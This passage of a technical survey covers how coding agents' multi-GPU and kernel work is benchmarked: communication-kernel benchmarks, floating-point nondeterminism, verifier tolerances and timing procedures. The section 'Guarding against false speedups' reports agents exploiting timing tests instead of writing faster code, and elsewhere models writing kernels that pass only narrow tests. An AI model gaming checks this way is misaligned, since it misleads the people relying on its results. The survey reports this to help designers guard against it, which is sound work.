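| Two processes take the same data | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| One process skips an all-reduce | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Gradients summed instead of averaged | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A custom kernel fails on the GPU | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
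| NCCL can't use the link between GPUs | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The network between machines is slow or misconfigured | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Two GPUs are enough to test most of the list, but some faults appear only with more. For example, a script might hard-code two processes, or split a model dimension that is divisible by 2 but not by 8.

Some developers save time by replacing large test runs with estimates. AMD's *Tuning agent* has a language model propose ways of dividing a training job among GPUs, then calculates whether each would fit in memory and how fast it would run. There are too many possible configurations to test them all on real hardware. An estimate can narrow down the options, but it can't show that the program avoids hangs or computes the right gradients.

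### Why the links between GPUs matter

Moving gradients between GPUs takes time, and how long depends on the connection. NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs directly, usually within one machine. Separate machines communicate over a network such as InfiniBand, which is usually much slower. Many consumer cards have neither. For example, the two RTX 4090s in ResearchEnvBench's container have no NVLink, so they have to use PCIe, the ordinary connection for expansion cards.

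The time GPUs take to exchange gradients depends on the speed of the links between them. For a model with one billion parameters, the gradients take up 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a common all-reduce method has each of eight GPUs send about 7 gigabytes. This takes about 16 milliseconds at the full NVLink speed of an H100 (450 gigabytes per second in each direction). It takes 140 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of a 400-gigabit-per-second network link.

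Communication between GPUs can take up a larger share of each training step as GPUs get faster. *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?* (Arora, 2026) reports that computing speed rose 7.2-fold between NVIDIA's A100 and B200, while communication became 3 times as fast within a machine and twice as fast between machines. If a step on A100s spends 80 milliseconds computing and then 20 communicating between machines, the same step on B200s would spend about 11 milliseconds computing and 10 communicating. Communication would grow from a fifth of the step to nearly half, and the whole step would be only 4.7 times as fast.

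The best way to divide the work changes with the hardware. Fan and colleagues' agent raised the speed of a public recipe for the model MiniMax-M2 by 164 percent. The recipe's developers had written it for a different kind of training on twice as many GPUs. The agent gained only 7 percent on a Llama recipe and nothing on a Mixtral recipe, both of which the vendors had tuned for the type of GPU used in the test.

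The same setting can matter in one version of a program and not in another. For the model GLM-4.5, the agent first moved some heavy communication from the network to the links inside each machine, and the speed hardly changed. It then made other parts of the training faster. When it tried sending that communication over the network again, the program ran about 38 percent slower. The original program had been so slow that the network delay hardly affected its speed.

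*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that speed depends on the links between GPUs, the software, the communication library and how the work is divided, as well as on the GPUs themselves. A benchmark that reports only "8 H100s" therefore leaves out much of what determines its scores.

### Can models write the communication code?

Most research code uses NCCL for communication between GPUs. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) explains that NCCL works best when moving large, continuous blocks of data. Programs with many small or irregular transfers can benefit from custom communication code, and two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can write it.

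*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 tasks from communication libraries and programs for running language models. Of these, 32 involve group operations such as all-reduce, 16 involve transfers between two devices, and 19 combine communication with computation. The rest cover supporting functions and the irregular traffic of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. The model being tested gets a source file with the important parts removed and has to fill them in. A hidden script then compiles the result, tests it on random inputs and compares its speed with an expert's version.

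The benchmark uses three kinds of hardware: a machine with eight NVIDIA B300s connected by NVLink, a group of NVIDIA GH200 machines connected by InfiniBand, and a group of machines with AMD MI325X GPUs and a different type of network. Repeating the whole benchmark requires access to all three.

Each model had one attempt per task:

| Model | Correct (%) | Correct and at least 95% as fast as the expert's code (%) | Average cost per task |
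|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4 | 30.7 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6 | 25.7 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 20.8 | $0.21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7 | 18.8 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7 | 17.8 | $0.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7 | 15.8 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.8 | 12.9 | $0.02 |

The ranking depends on how many attempts each model gets. Ma and colleagues also let Gemini and Claude revise their code, using error messages and speed measurements, until each model's attempts cost about as much as GPT-5.5's single attempt. Gemini's share of correct solutions rose to 66.3 percent and Claude's to 61.4 percent, both above GPT-5.5's. Because GPT-5.5 couldn't revise its code, the comparison shows which model performed best for about two dollars, but not which would perform best as an agent.

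Many failures came from gaps in the models' knowledge of a library. One task required MSCCL++, a specialized communication library from Microsoft, and none of the seven models produced code that compiled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had five attempts and used a different nonexistent file name in each of the last four. An agent with a shell could have looked up the real name in the library's source code, so these scores probably understate what agents can do.

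Other failures appeared only when the code ran. In one task, some threads had to prepare data while another waited for it. GPT-5.5's code ran the waiting thread first and hung forever. Gemini's code had the same mistake but limited the wait, so it went on to read data that wasn't there and produced a wrong answer, which only a check of the output could catch.

Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 tasks, all for GPUs connected by NVLink in one machine. The model receives working PyTorch code that communicates through NCCL and has to replace it with a CUDA kernel that moves the data directly. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 28 tasks on the first attempt, 22 of them with code faster than the original. With three attempts per task, it solved 36 and beat the original in 27. Of the nine tasks on data parallelism, the method DDP uses, it solved one on the first attempt and two when given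 three attempts. These tasks require replacing NCCL rather than using it, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 can't write a DDP script.

Weaker models mostly wrote kernels that failed to compile, while stronger ones more often wrote kernels that compiled but returned wrong results or hung. Together AI also ran Gemini 3 Pro as an agent that could compile, test and revise its code. The agent solved 35 tasks, compared with 24 when the model had a single attempt and 30 when it had three separate attempts. It stopped improving after about 20 revisions. Most of the gain came from fixing simple errors, and mistakes in coordinating the GPUs remained.

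The models in both benchmarks are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose changes compiled every time in SWE-GPU-Bench. Newer models may therefore have fewer compilation failures here too, which would make hangs and wrong results a larger share of the failures.

*FastKernels* (2026) points out that both benchmarks test each program in isolation. It instead tests communication kernels inside complete models that run across several GPUs, where a kernel's speed also depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

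### Measuring whether a program scales

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) includes an experiment on up to 16 GPUs in four machines. Agents had to write distributed versions of 20 machine-learning tasks, including attention, synchronized batch normalization and one step of an optimizer. The GPUs were AMD MI300As, so the agents used RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL. The test program distributed the inputs and collected the outputs, but the agents wrote all the communication code in between.

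The benchmark measures parallel efficiency, the speedup per GPU. If the reference version takes time B on one GPU and the agent's version takes time T on P GPUs, the efficiency is:

`efficiency = B / (P × T)`

This formula is for strong scaling, in which the total work stays the same, such as a batch of 256 split among more GPUs. In weak scaling, the work grows with the number of GPUs, such as when each GPU always gets 32 examples. The formula then becomes `r × B / (P × T)`, where r is the new amount of work divided by the original amount.

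Many studies use the program's own time on one GPU as B. Budanaz and colleagues use PyTorch's time instead, because "slow code scales well." A program that computes slowly spends a smaller share of its time communicating, so adding GPUs helps it more. Suppose PyTorch takes 100 milliseconds on one GPU, and two agents submit these programs:

| Program | Time on 1 GPU | Time on 16 GPUs | Efficiency against itself | Efficiency against PyTorch |
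|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ms | 26 ms | 96% | 24% |
| B | 80 ms | 10 ms | 50% | 63% |

Program A looks almost perfect when compared with itself, but program B finishes the same work in less than half the time. Comparing both with PyTorch correctly ranks B above A.

A run's time is how long the slowest GPU takes, because the result isn't complete until every GPU has finished. A GPU count is included only if both versions produced correct results on it, because code that works on fewer GPUs can fail on more. For example, a program that the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote to exchange data among all the GPUs failed on 16 GPUs, where PyTorch's own distributed version still ran.

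Qwen3.8-27B did best overall. When it was given a page of hints about RCCL, 8 of its 11 programs ran faster than PyTorch's distributed version on 16 GPUs, and the average speedup across all 11 was 1.56. The other two models, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B, reached 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed.

The 11 programs leave out the tasks for which Qwen3.8-27B had no result to compare. Across all 20 tasks, it beat PyTorch on 8, or 40 percent. The results also show no sign that the hints helped. Qwen3.8-27B solved 12 tasks with them and 15 without, and OSS-120B solved 10 with them and 11 without. Each model attempted each task once. The researchers estimated that the comparison could reliably detect a change in Qwen3.8-27B's speed only if it was at least 2.7-fold.

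## Why does the same code give different numbers on different GPUs?

A GPU rounds the result of nearly every addition, so a sum depends on the order in which the GPU adds the terms. That order can change with the GPU model, the library version and the number of inputs in a batch. The differences usually start in the last digits, but training and text generation can magnify them until a model gives a different answer. A verifier that requires identical numbers will therefore reject some correct work.

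### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 has no effect:

`(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0`

`(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1`

The hardware rounds correctly in both cases. The 1 survives in the second line only because the large numbers have already cancelled.

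Lower precision makes the effect larger. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, in which 256 + 1 gives 256.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but it gets 102 different totals, all tiny. Each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU often splits such a sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums, so a different split can change the last digits.

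### What changes the order or the precision

Some kernels use atomic operations to let many threads add to the same memory location. These operations ensure that no addition is lost, but the order of the additions depends on when each thread reaches that location. Two runs on the same GPU with the same input can therefore give different results.

Most kernels avoid this by combining their partial sums in a fixed order. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results each time. Generating text with a language model normally involves no atomic additions. Training is more likely to vary between runs, because FlashAttention's backward pass commonly uses atomic additions.

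Libraries also choose among several algorithms for the same operation. For convolutions, cuDNN can time the candidates and keep the fastest. According to PyTorch's documentation, noise in these timings can lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine. The fastest algorithm can also differ between GPUs.

PyTorch also chooses among several attention kernels, and not all of them are deterministic. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B repeatedly processed the same 117-token prompt on an H100, with no other requests in the batch. The output still varied, and the researchers traced this to a cuDNN attention kernel that PyTorch had selected by default.

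Batch size can change the result because a small batch may not keep every core busy. The library can then split each sum among more cores, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same row of numbers by the same matrix twice, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669. The example is extreme because the individual products reach a million and mostly cancel.

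Several other choices depend on the batch. According to *Detent* (2026), FlashAttention-3 uses the batch to set how many pieces to split a calculation into, and the choice of all-reduce algorithm depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

On a server that handles many requests at once, the batch changes with the load, so the same request can get different answers. Other programs on the GPU can have a similar effect. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that vLLM sets the size of its cache from the GPU memory that is free at startup. The cache size affects which requests share a batch, and therefore the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

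Two GPUs can also use different precision for the same line of code. NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation on have a mode called TF32, which speeds up 32-bit matrix operations by rounding their inputs to about three decimal digits. PyTorch has long allowed TF32 for convolutions by default. The V100 doesn't support it, so the same image-model script runs at higher precision on a V100 than on an A100.

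GPUs differ in the number and size of their compute units, and libraries divide the work to suit them, so results can differ even at the same precision. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that settings that force identical results on one type of GPU don't guarantee them across different types. Models trained on an H100 and a V100 can reach similar accuracy but disagree on many individual predictions.

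### What seeds and deterministic modes guarantee

A random seed fixes the random choices in a program, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. It doesn't fix the order of addition, which PyTorch controls with separate settings:

| Setting | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)` | PyTorch's random choices | The algorithm and the order of addition |
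| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | How cuDNN chooses a convolution algorithm | The results of that algorithm, if it is nondeterministic |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` | The results of convolutions | All other operations |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | The results of PyTorch's operations in general | Custom kernels that ignore the setting |

With all four, a script that uses only PyTorch's own operations should repeat exactly, but only on the same machine with the same software.

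The last setting can also stop a working program, because PyTorch raises an error when an operation has no deterministic version. A benchmark designer who turns the setting on for every task may therefore break some repositories, and an agent may then spend time fixing a problem that the benchmark created.

Making training deterministic sometimes means replacing a fast kernel with a slower one. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* covers several object-detection models that use a specialized attention kernel by default because it is faster. Users who want deterministic training have to switch to a version written in ordinary PyTorch.

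The most detailed measurements of how much determinism slows code down come from language-model servers. These can use batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

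LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program for serving language models, based on the same idea. vLLM now has one too, but how much it slows vLLM down depends heavily on how people use it. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports a 45 percent drop in throughput on a GH200 handling 32 requests at once. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) reports a slowdown of only about 4 percent on an RTX 5070 Ti, although other programs were sharing that GPU.

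Other kinds of models have fewer options. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions RepDL, a library for training and running models with bit-for-bit identical results. The paper's researchers knew of no tested equivalent of batch-invariant kernels for text-to-image models, whose output also depends on the batch.

### How much a model's answers change

A language model generates text one token at a time, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. It gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City." When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

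A different response can still be correct, so Rane measured how often the grade changed. Rane ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in vLLM on one RTX 5070 Ti, a Blackwell card. The model answered 3,380 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Rane planned the comparisons and the rules for judging them before the main runs.

Some runs used the same settings, either after a restart or with the questions in a different order. Others turned on one of seven features that change the speed but shouldn't change the answers, such as reusing earlier work on a shared prompt opening. Two more runs stored some of the model's numbers in 8 bits, which does reduce precision:

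| Change | Different text, standard kernels (%) | Different grade, standard kernels (%) | Different grade, batch-invariant kernels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 24.6 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Different question order | 29.0 | 1.72 | 0 |
| One of seven speed features | 28.5 to 31.0 | 1.47 to 1.78 | 0 |
| 8-bit cache | 54.2 | 3.36 | 3.91 |
| 8-bit weights | 55.4 | 3.38 | 3.43 |

The speed features changed grades about as often as reordering the questions did. On one word problem, the model correctly answered 26 after each restart. With reuse of prompt openings turned on, the first 46 percent of its response was the same, but then it added one word while restating a sentence and ended up with 13.

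With the standard kernels, overall accuracy stayed within half a point of the reference because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A verifier that checks only the overall score would rarely detect these changes, but one that compares individual answers with a stored list would report errors after a simple restart.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 1.2 to 2.3 percent of grades changed when the researchers reran four models on math word problems with identical settings. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 9.8 percent of grades on such problems changed under a heavier and more varied server load. The same model with the same prompt scored between 61.0 and 64.3 percent, so it could pass or fail a task that required 63 percent depending on how busy the server was.

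Batch size may matter mainly because it affects which kernels run. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* compared batches of 8 and 256 sequences using the same kernels, and 99.3 percent of the token probabilities agreed. Changing the kernels made a larger difference. The model processed fixed text in this test, so small differences couldn't build up as they do when it generates its own.

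Upgrading the hardware can change the kernels as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that responses in bf16 changed with the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU model. It recommends 32-bit precision for scores reported from a single run without random sampling. This reduces the variation but takes more memory and time.

### Setting a tolerance for one calculation

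When an agent writes a kernel, the verifier can compare each number in the kernel's output with a reference. If the tolerance is too small, the verifier will reject a correct kernel that adds its terms in a different order. If the tolerance is too large, a kernel with a mistake can pass.

HPCAgent-Bench accepts an output value x if its distance from the reference value r is within this limit:

`|x − r| ≤ a + t × |r|`

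For 32-bit numbers, t is 0.001 and a is normally 0.00001. The second term allows an error of 0.1 percent, which is almost nothing when r is close to zero. But a sum can come out close to zero because large terms cancelled, and its rounding error then depends on the large terms. Budanaz and colleagues therefore raise a, where necessary, to:

`a = ε × √n × M`

Here n is the number of terms in each sum, M is the largest absolute value in the reference output, and ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers.

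If each rounding error is equally likely to be positive or negative, many of them cancel, so the total error typically grows with the square root of the number of additions. After 10,000 additions, it is about 100 times a single error, rather than 10,000 times.

Suppose each output is a sum of 10,000 terms and the largest reference value is 50. The formula gives:

`a = 0.00000012 × 100 × 50 = 0.0006`

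A value whose reference is 0 can then be off by 0.0006, which is 60 times the normal allowance. If the reference is 2, the value can be off by 0.0026, because the 0.1 percent term adds 0.002. If the allowance grew with n instead of its square root, a would be 0.06, large enough to hide many mistakes.

The square-root rule is too loose for bf16, where ε is about 0.008. With 10,000 terms, it would allow an error of 78 percent of the largest output. For 16-bit formats, Budanaz and colleagues use a limit that grows with the logarithm of n, based on adding the terms in pairs and then adding the pairs together. This lowers the allowed error to about 6 percent. For most other formats, the benchmark does not grade a calculation if rounding error alone could exceed the percentage tolerance, which happens at about 70 million terms for 32-bit numbers.

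A kernel could also make a small error in every value and still stay within the limit for each one, so a further check measures the error of the whole output.

The researchers tested their tolerances by corrupting correct outputs in 17 ways. The tolerances used in their experiments accepted at most 7.0 percent of the corrupted outputs for scientific programs and 2.1 percent for simpler loops. Adding the whole-output check reduced the figure for scientific programs to at most 3.2 percent. The error in correct programs was less than 4 percent of what this check allows.

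The rule also worked fairly well on different hardware. Budanaz and colleagues took GPU programs that agents had written for an AMD MI300A, left out those that relied on AMD-only features, and graded the remaining 512 on an NVIDIA GH200. Of these, 493 still passed.

A tolerance wide enough for TF32 also lets an agent make a 32-bit program faster just by lowering its precision. The task instructions should specify whether this is allowed, because otherwise it depends on how wide the tolerance happens to be.

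### Setting a range for a trained model

No simple formula predicts how far two correct training runs will drift apart, because each update starts from the result of the last one. In the Amazon experiments on training speed, the losses of correct runs began to diverge at the third step. A verifier for a trained model therefore needs an acceptance range based on repeated runs of a reference solution.

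Suppose a task asks an agent to train an image model using a paper's method. The designer runs the reference solution five times with different seeds and gets accuracies of 90.8, 90.8, 91.0, 91.3 and 91.6 percent. The average is 91.1 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Suppose also that leaving out the paper's method lowers the average to 90.2, with the same spread. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, three possible rules would work like this:

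| Rule | Accepted accuracy (%) | Correct solutions rejected | Solutions without the method accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, between the lowest and highest reference runs | 90.8 to 91.6 | 33% | 4% |
| One run, within a 95% prediction range | 90.05 to 92.15 | 5% | 67% |
| Average of four runs, within a 95% prediction range | 90.45 to 91.75 | 5% | 7% |

The first range is too narrow. A sixth correct run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all six, so it has a one-in-three chance of coming first or last and falling outside the range. The second range accepts nearly all correct solutions, but it also accepts two-thirds of the solutions that leave out the method the task is about. Averaging four runs separates correct solutions from these much better, but takes four times as much GPU time for each agent.

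Setting only a minimum accuracy would avoid about half of these wrong rejections, because results above the range would pass. A result far above the reference would still be worth checking, since the agent might have trained on the test data.

A single comparison is even less reliable when a task rewards any improvement over a baseline. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a test in which the only change to a small language model's training code was a renamed variable. A check based on one run accepted this as an improvement in 8 of 20 attempts. Averaging runs of both versions reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

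The reference runs must also include the kinds of variation that the agent's solution will face. Rane built an automatic check that estimated normal variation from two restarts and tested a third against it. The check failed one of the restarts even though nothing had changed. The two restarts used for the estimate happened to differ on only 25 grades, while another pair differed on 62. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, including some with the questions in a different order. If agents may use either an A100 or an H100, the designer should run the reference on both, because five runs on an A100 don't show how the results change on an H100.

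## Does a measured speedup hold on another machine?

A speedup is the ratio of two running times, and both change on another machine. Large speedups usually remain, though their size changes, while small ones can disappear. Some code written for one chip doesn't run on another. Even on a single machine, careless measurement can show a speedup that isn't real.

### Why GPU timing is delicate

The CPU doesn't wait for a kernel to finish, so a timer in the Python script may measure only the launch. If a launch takes 10 microseconds and the kernel then runs for 2 milliseconds, a script that reads the clock right after the launch will make the kernel look 200 times faster than it is. The usual solution is to have the CPU place markers, called CUDA events, in the GPU's queue before and after the kernel. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the script reads the difference once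 the GPU has finished.

The first few runs are often slow because the software is still loading GPU code, reserving memory and choosing algorithms. Later runs can be too fast if the test repeats a calculation on the same data, because some of that data may still be in the L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip that all the cores share. In a real model, other operations would probably have replaced that data.

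GPUs also change their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits. Suppose the baseline runs on a cool GPU at 1,800 MHz, and the agent's code runs after the GPU has warmed up and slowed to 1,500 MHz. If arithmetic limits the code's speed, the measured speedup would be 0.83 even if the agent's code were identical to the baseline. Other programs on the same GPU cause similar errors because they compete for its cores, cache and memory.

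### A sound timing procedure

Benchmark designers can control most of these effects. The example settings below come from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels from NVIDIA:

1. Reserve the GPU for one program at a time and lock its clock speed. SOL-ExecBench locks NVIDIA's B200 at 1,500 MHz.
2. Check the new code's output on inputs that the agent hasn't seen, and time the code only if it passes.
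3. Run the baseline and the new code several times without recording anything. SOL-ExecBench uses 10 of these warm-up runs.
4. Before each timed run, supply fresh copies of the inputs and clear the L2 cache. SOL-ExecBench does this by overwriting 256 megabytes of GPU memory.
5. Place a CUDA event before and after the code, and wait for the GPU to finish before reading the times.
6. Repeat the measurement many times. SOL-ExecBench makes three sets of 50. Alternating between the baseline and the new code also helps, because a gradual change in the machine then affects both.
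7. Compare the medians, and test whether the difference is larger than the noise.
8. Publish the times themselves, along with the baseline code, the GPU, its clock speed and the software versions.

Locking the GPU's clock speed makes results easier to repeat, but it usually requires administrator rights, which users of a rented container may not have. It also slows arithmetic without slowing the GPU's memory, so a speedup measured at the locked speed can differ from the one users get in normal operation.

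### How KernelBench measures speed

Even with careful timing, a measured speedup depends on what the new code is compared with. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares it with ordinary PyTorch, and many later benchmarks do the same. A model receives working PyTorch code and has to write a faster version, usually with its own CUDA kernels. The 250 tasks are divided into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models.

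The test program compares the new code's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs, then times both. The main score counts solutions that are correct and also exceed a chosen speedup, p:

`fast_p = (correct solutions with a speedup above p) / (all tasks)`

OpenAI's o1, for example, wrote correct code for 56 percent of the Level 2 tasks (its fast_0), but its code was both correct and faster than PyTorch for only 24 percent (its fast_1).

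Ouyang and colleagues used three warm-up runs and 100 timed ones, with nothing else running on the GPU. The standard deviation stayed below 3 percent of the average, so the timings were fairly stable. The choice of baseline mattered much more. PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, which carries out each operation as the script reaches it. Its `torch.compile` mode first looks for ways to combine operations. DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the single-operation tasks beat eager mode in 12 percent of cases and `torch.compile` in 38 percent. Although `torch.compile` is meant to be faster, it was easier to beat because it adds a small delay to every run, which matters when the operation is short.

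### The same kernels on six GPUs

The researchers also ran the same kernels on six types of GPU, each time comparing them with PyTorch on that GPU. These are the shares of DeepSeek-R1's solutions that were correct and faster than eager mode:

| GPU | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| H100 | 16 | 42 | 2 |
| A100 | 16 | 38 | 2 |
| L4 | 15 | 36 | 2 |
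| T4 | 22 | 46 | 2 |
| A10G | 12 | 47 | 0 |

On Level 2, the model would get credit for 11 more tasks on an A10G than on an L40S with the same code. This kind of score can exaggerate small differences, since a kernel that goes from 0.98 to 1.02 times PyTorch's speed counts as a new success. It can also hide large differences, because the total stays the same if ten kernels fall below PyTorch's speed and ten others rise above it.

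Part of the difference may come from the L40S's large L2 cache, which can hold many intermediate results. Combining operations therefore saves fewer trips to main memory than on the T4 and A10G, which have only a few megabytes of cache. The host machines could also have affected the results, since Ouyang and colleagues rented four of the six GPU types through a cloud service.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 which GPU it was writing code for didn't help. On an H100, its code beat PyTorch on 35 percent of the Level 2 tasks with the GPU's specifications in the prompt, compared with 42 percent without them. It made only one attempt at each task, so the drop could be chance.

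### Repairs to KernelBench

Critics soon found problems with KernelBench's correctness tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some tasks have nearly the same answer for every input. One task averages the outputs of a softmax, which always add up to 1, so the answer depends only on the number of outputs. The tests also used a single set of input sizes and memory layouts, and accepted a kernel whose threads were not properly coordinated.

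KernelBench's developers responded with version 0.1, which has larger problems and more varied inputs. Larger problems also make the timing more accurate, because fixed delays make up a smaller share of each run. At PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, one team argued that no set of tests is enough and that AI-written kernels should come with formal proofs of correctness. The team has proved solutions to all 100 Level 1 tasks, most of them written by AI agents. Even with a proof, someone would still have to measure the kernel's speed.

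*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed both the baseline and the correctness tests. The original baseline multiplied 32-bit matrices at full precision, while a submitted kernel could use the faster but less precise TF32 mode. *KernelBench-Verified* turned on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline too, with one line of code. It also tested each kernel on inputs that were larger, smaller or negative, because some models had written code that worked only for the narrow range of values in the original tests.

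Together, these changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels went from faster than PyTorch to slower on average. The average is a geometric mean, in which one kernel that is twice as fast cancels out another that is half as fast. On Level 2, the new baseline caused nearly all of the drop, lowering the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra correctness tests lowered it only to 0.85. The tests had a larger effect on Level 1, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new baseline lowered it to 0.90.

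In 32-bit, none of the seven models averaged a speedup above 1, although GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 percent of the problems. In bf16, where PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on Level 2. The low 32-bit scores therefore don't show that the model can't write fast kernels.

Turning on TF32 is fair if submitted kernels may also use it. If a task requires full 32-bit precision, rejecting less precise kernels is the better solution. The study also gave each model five separate attempts without letting it compile or time its code, so an agent would probably do better. But comparing the kernels with `torch.compile` would probably have lowered the Level 2 and 3 scores.

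Researchers also disagree about whether a kernel has to work for other input sizes. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because programmers often tune CUDA code for particular sizes. The system in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) retests nearly all of its new best kernels at other sizes and on extreme values, and 95.9 percent of those retested passed. Fixed sizes may be enough for a kernel that will run inside one known model, but a kernel for a general-purpose library needs the stricter test.

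### Guarding against false speedups

Agents have also exploited weaknesses in timing tests instead of writing faster code. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 percent of their optimization agents' submissions for this. SOL-ExecBench now runs each submission in a separate process, uses fresh random inputs and checks that the timing functions are intact. A language model reviews the source code, and a person inspects any solution that might become a new baseline.

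Budanaz and colleagues use secret inputs in HPCAgent-Bench and flag speeds that the hardware couldn't deliver. They sent 54 of 10,633 graded answers for manual inspection. This rate isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's, because the two benchmarks use different agents and different rules for flagging answers.

Guards can also exclude legitimate code. SOL-ExecBench bans CUDA streams, which let a GPU overlap independent pieces of work. Lin and colleagues accept the ban because large language model kernels rarely gain much from streams, but they acknowledge that some submissions may be unable to match a baseline that uses streams.

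### When the reference solution isn't measurably faster

A benchmark can't measure an agent's improvement if its own example of faster code isn't measurably faster. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four benchmarks of short Python functions: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each of the 1,538 tasks comes with a standard solution and one that is supposed to be faster. EffiBench and Mercury originally timed each solution only once, and the other two timed it five or six times.

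Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times for every task. Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions, or 6.11 percent, were significantly faster. The researchers then read the code for 308 of the remaining tasks. In 99 of these, the "faster" solution made no meaningful change to performance; one only rearranged some conditions. The other 209 had a plausible improvement, but the test inputs were too small to reveal it.

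More repetitions alone wouldn't fix most of these tasks. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 of them, about a quarter of the "faster" solutions then measured as significantly faster. These were CPU programs, but small inputs cause the same problem on a GPU, where launching a kernel can take longer than running it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied larger changes to real software projects, again on CPUs. They took the official solutions from three benchmarks and ran each one three times on four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors, but their chips came from different generations of Intel and AMD. Before accepting a task, each benchmark had required its official solution to meet a rule about speed. The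 researchers checked whether it still met that rule in all 12 runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Although the figure for GSO is low, 91 of the 102 solutions were faster every time. GSO's rule is stricter than that and generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast. Passing 12 times in a row is also hard, since a solution with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each run would do so only 54 percent of the time.

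SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, even though its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. Half of its official solutions barely changed the running time or made it longer, so even a little noise can decide whether a solution looks faster. The performance tasks in SWE-GPU-Bench also compare the speed of code before and after a change, so a small gain there could be hard to tell from noise.

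Combining many speedups into one score causes further disagreement. The GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards had eight agents in common and ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. SWE-fficiency's formula gives slow solutions so much weight that an agent's ten worst tasks can account for 58.5 to 82.8 percent of the weight in its score.

### How HPCAgent-Bench decides whether code is faster

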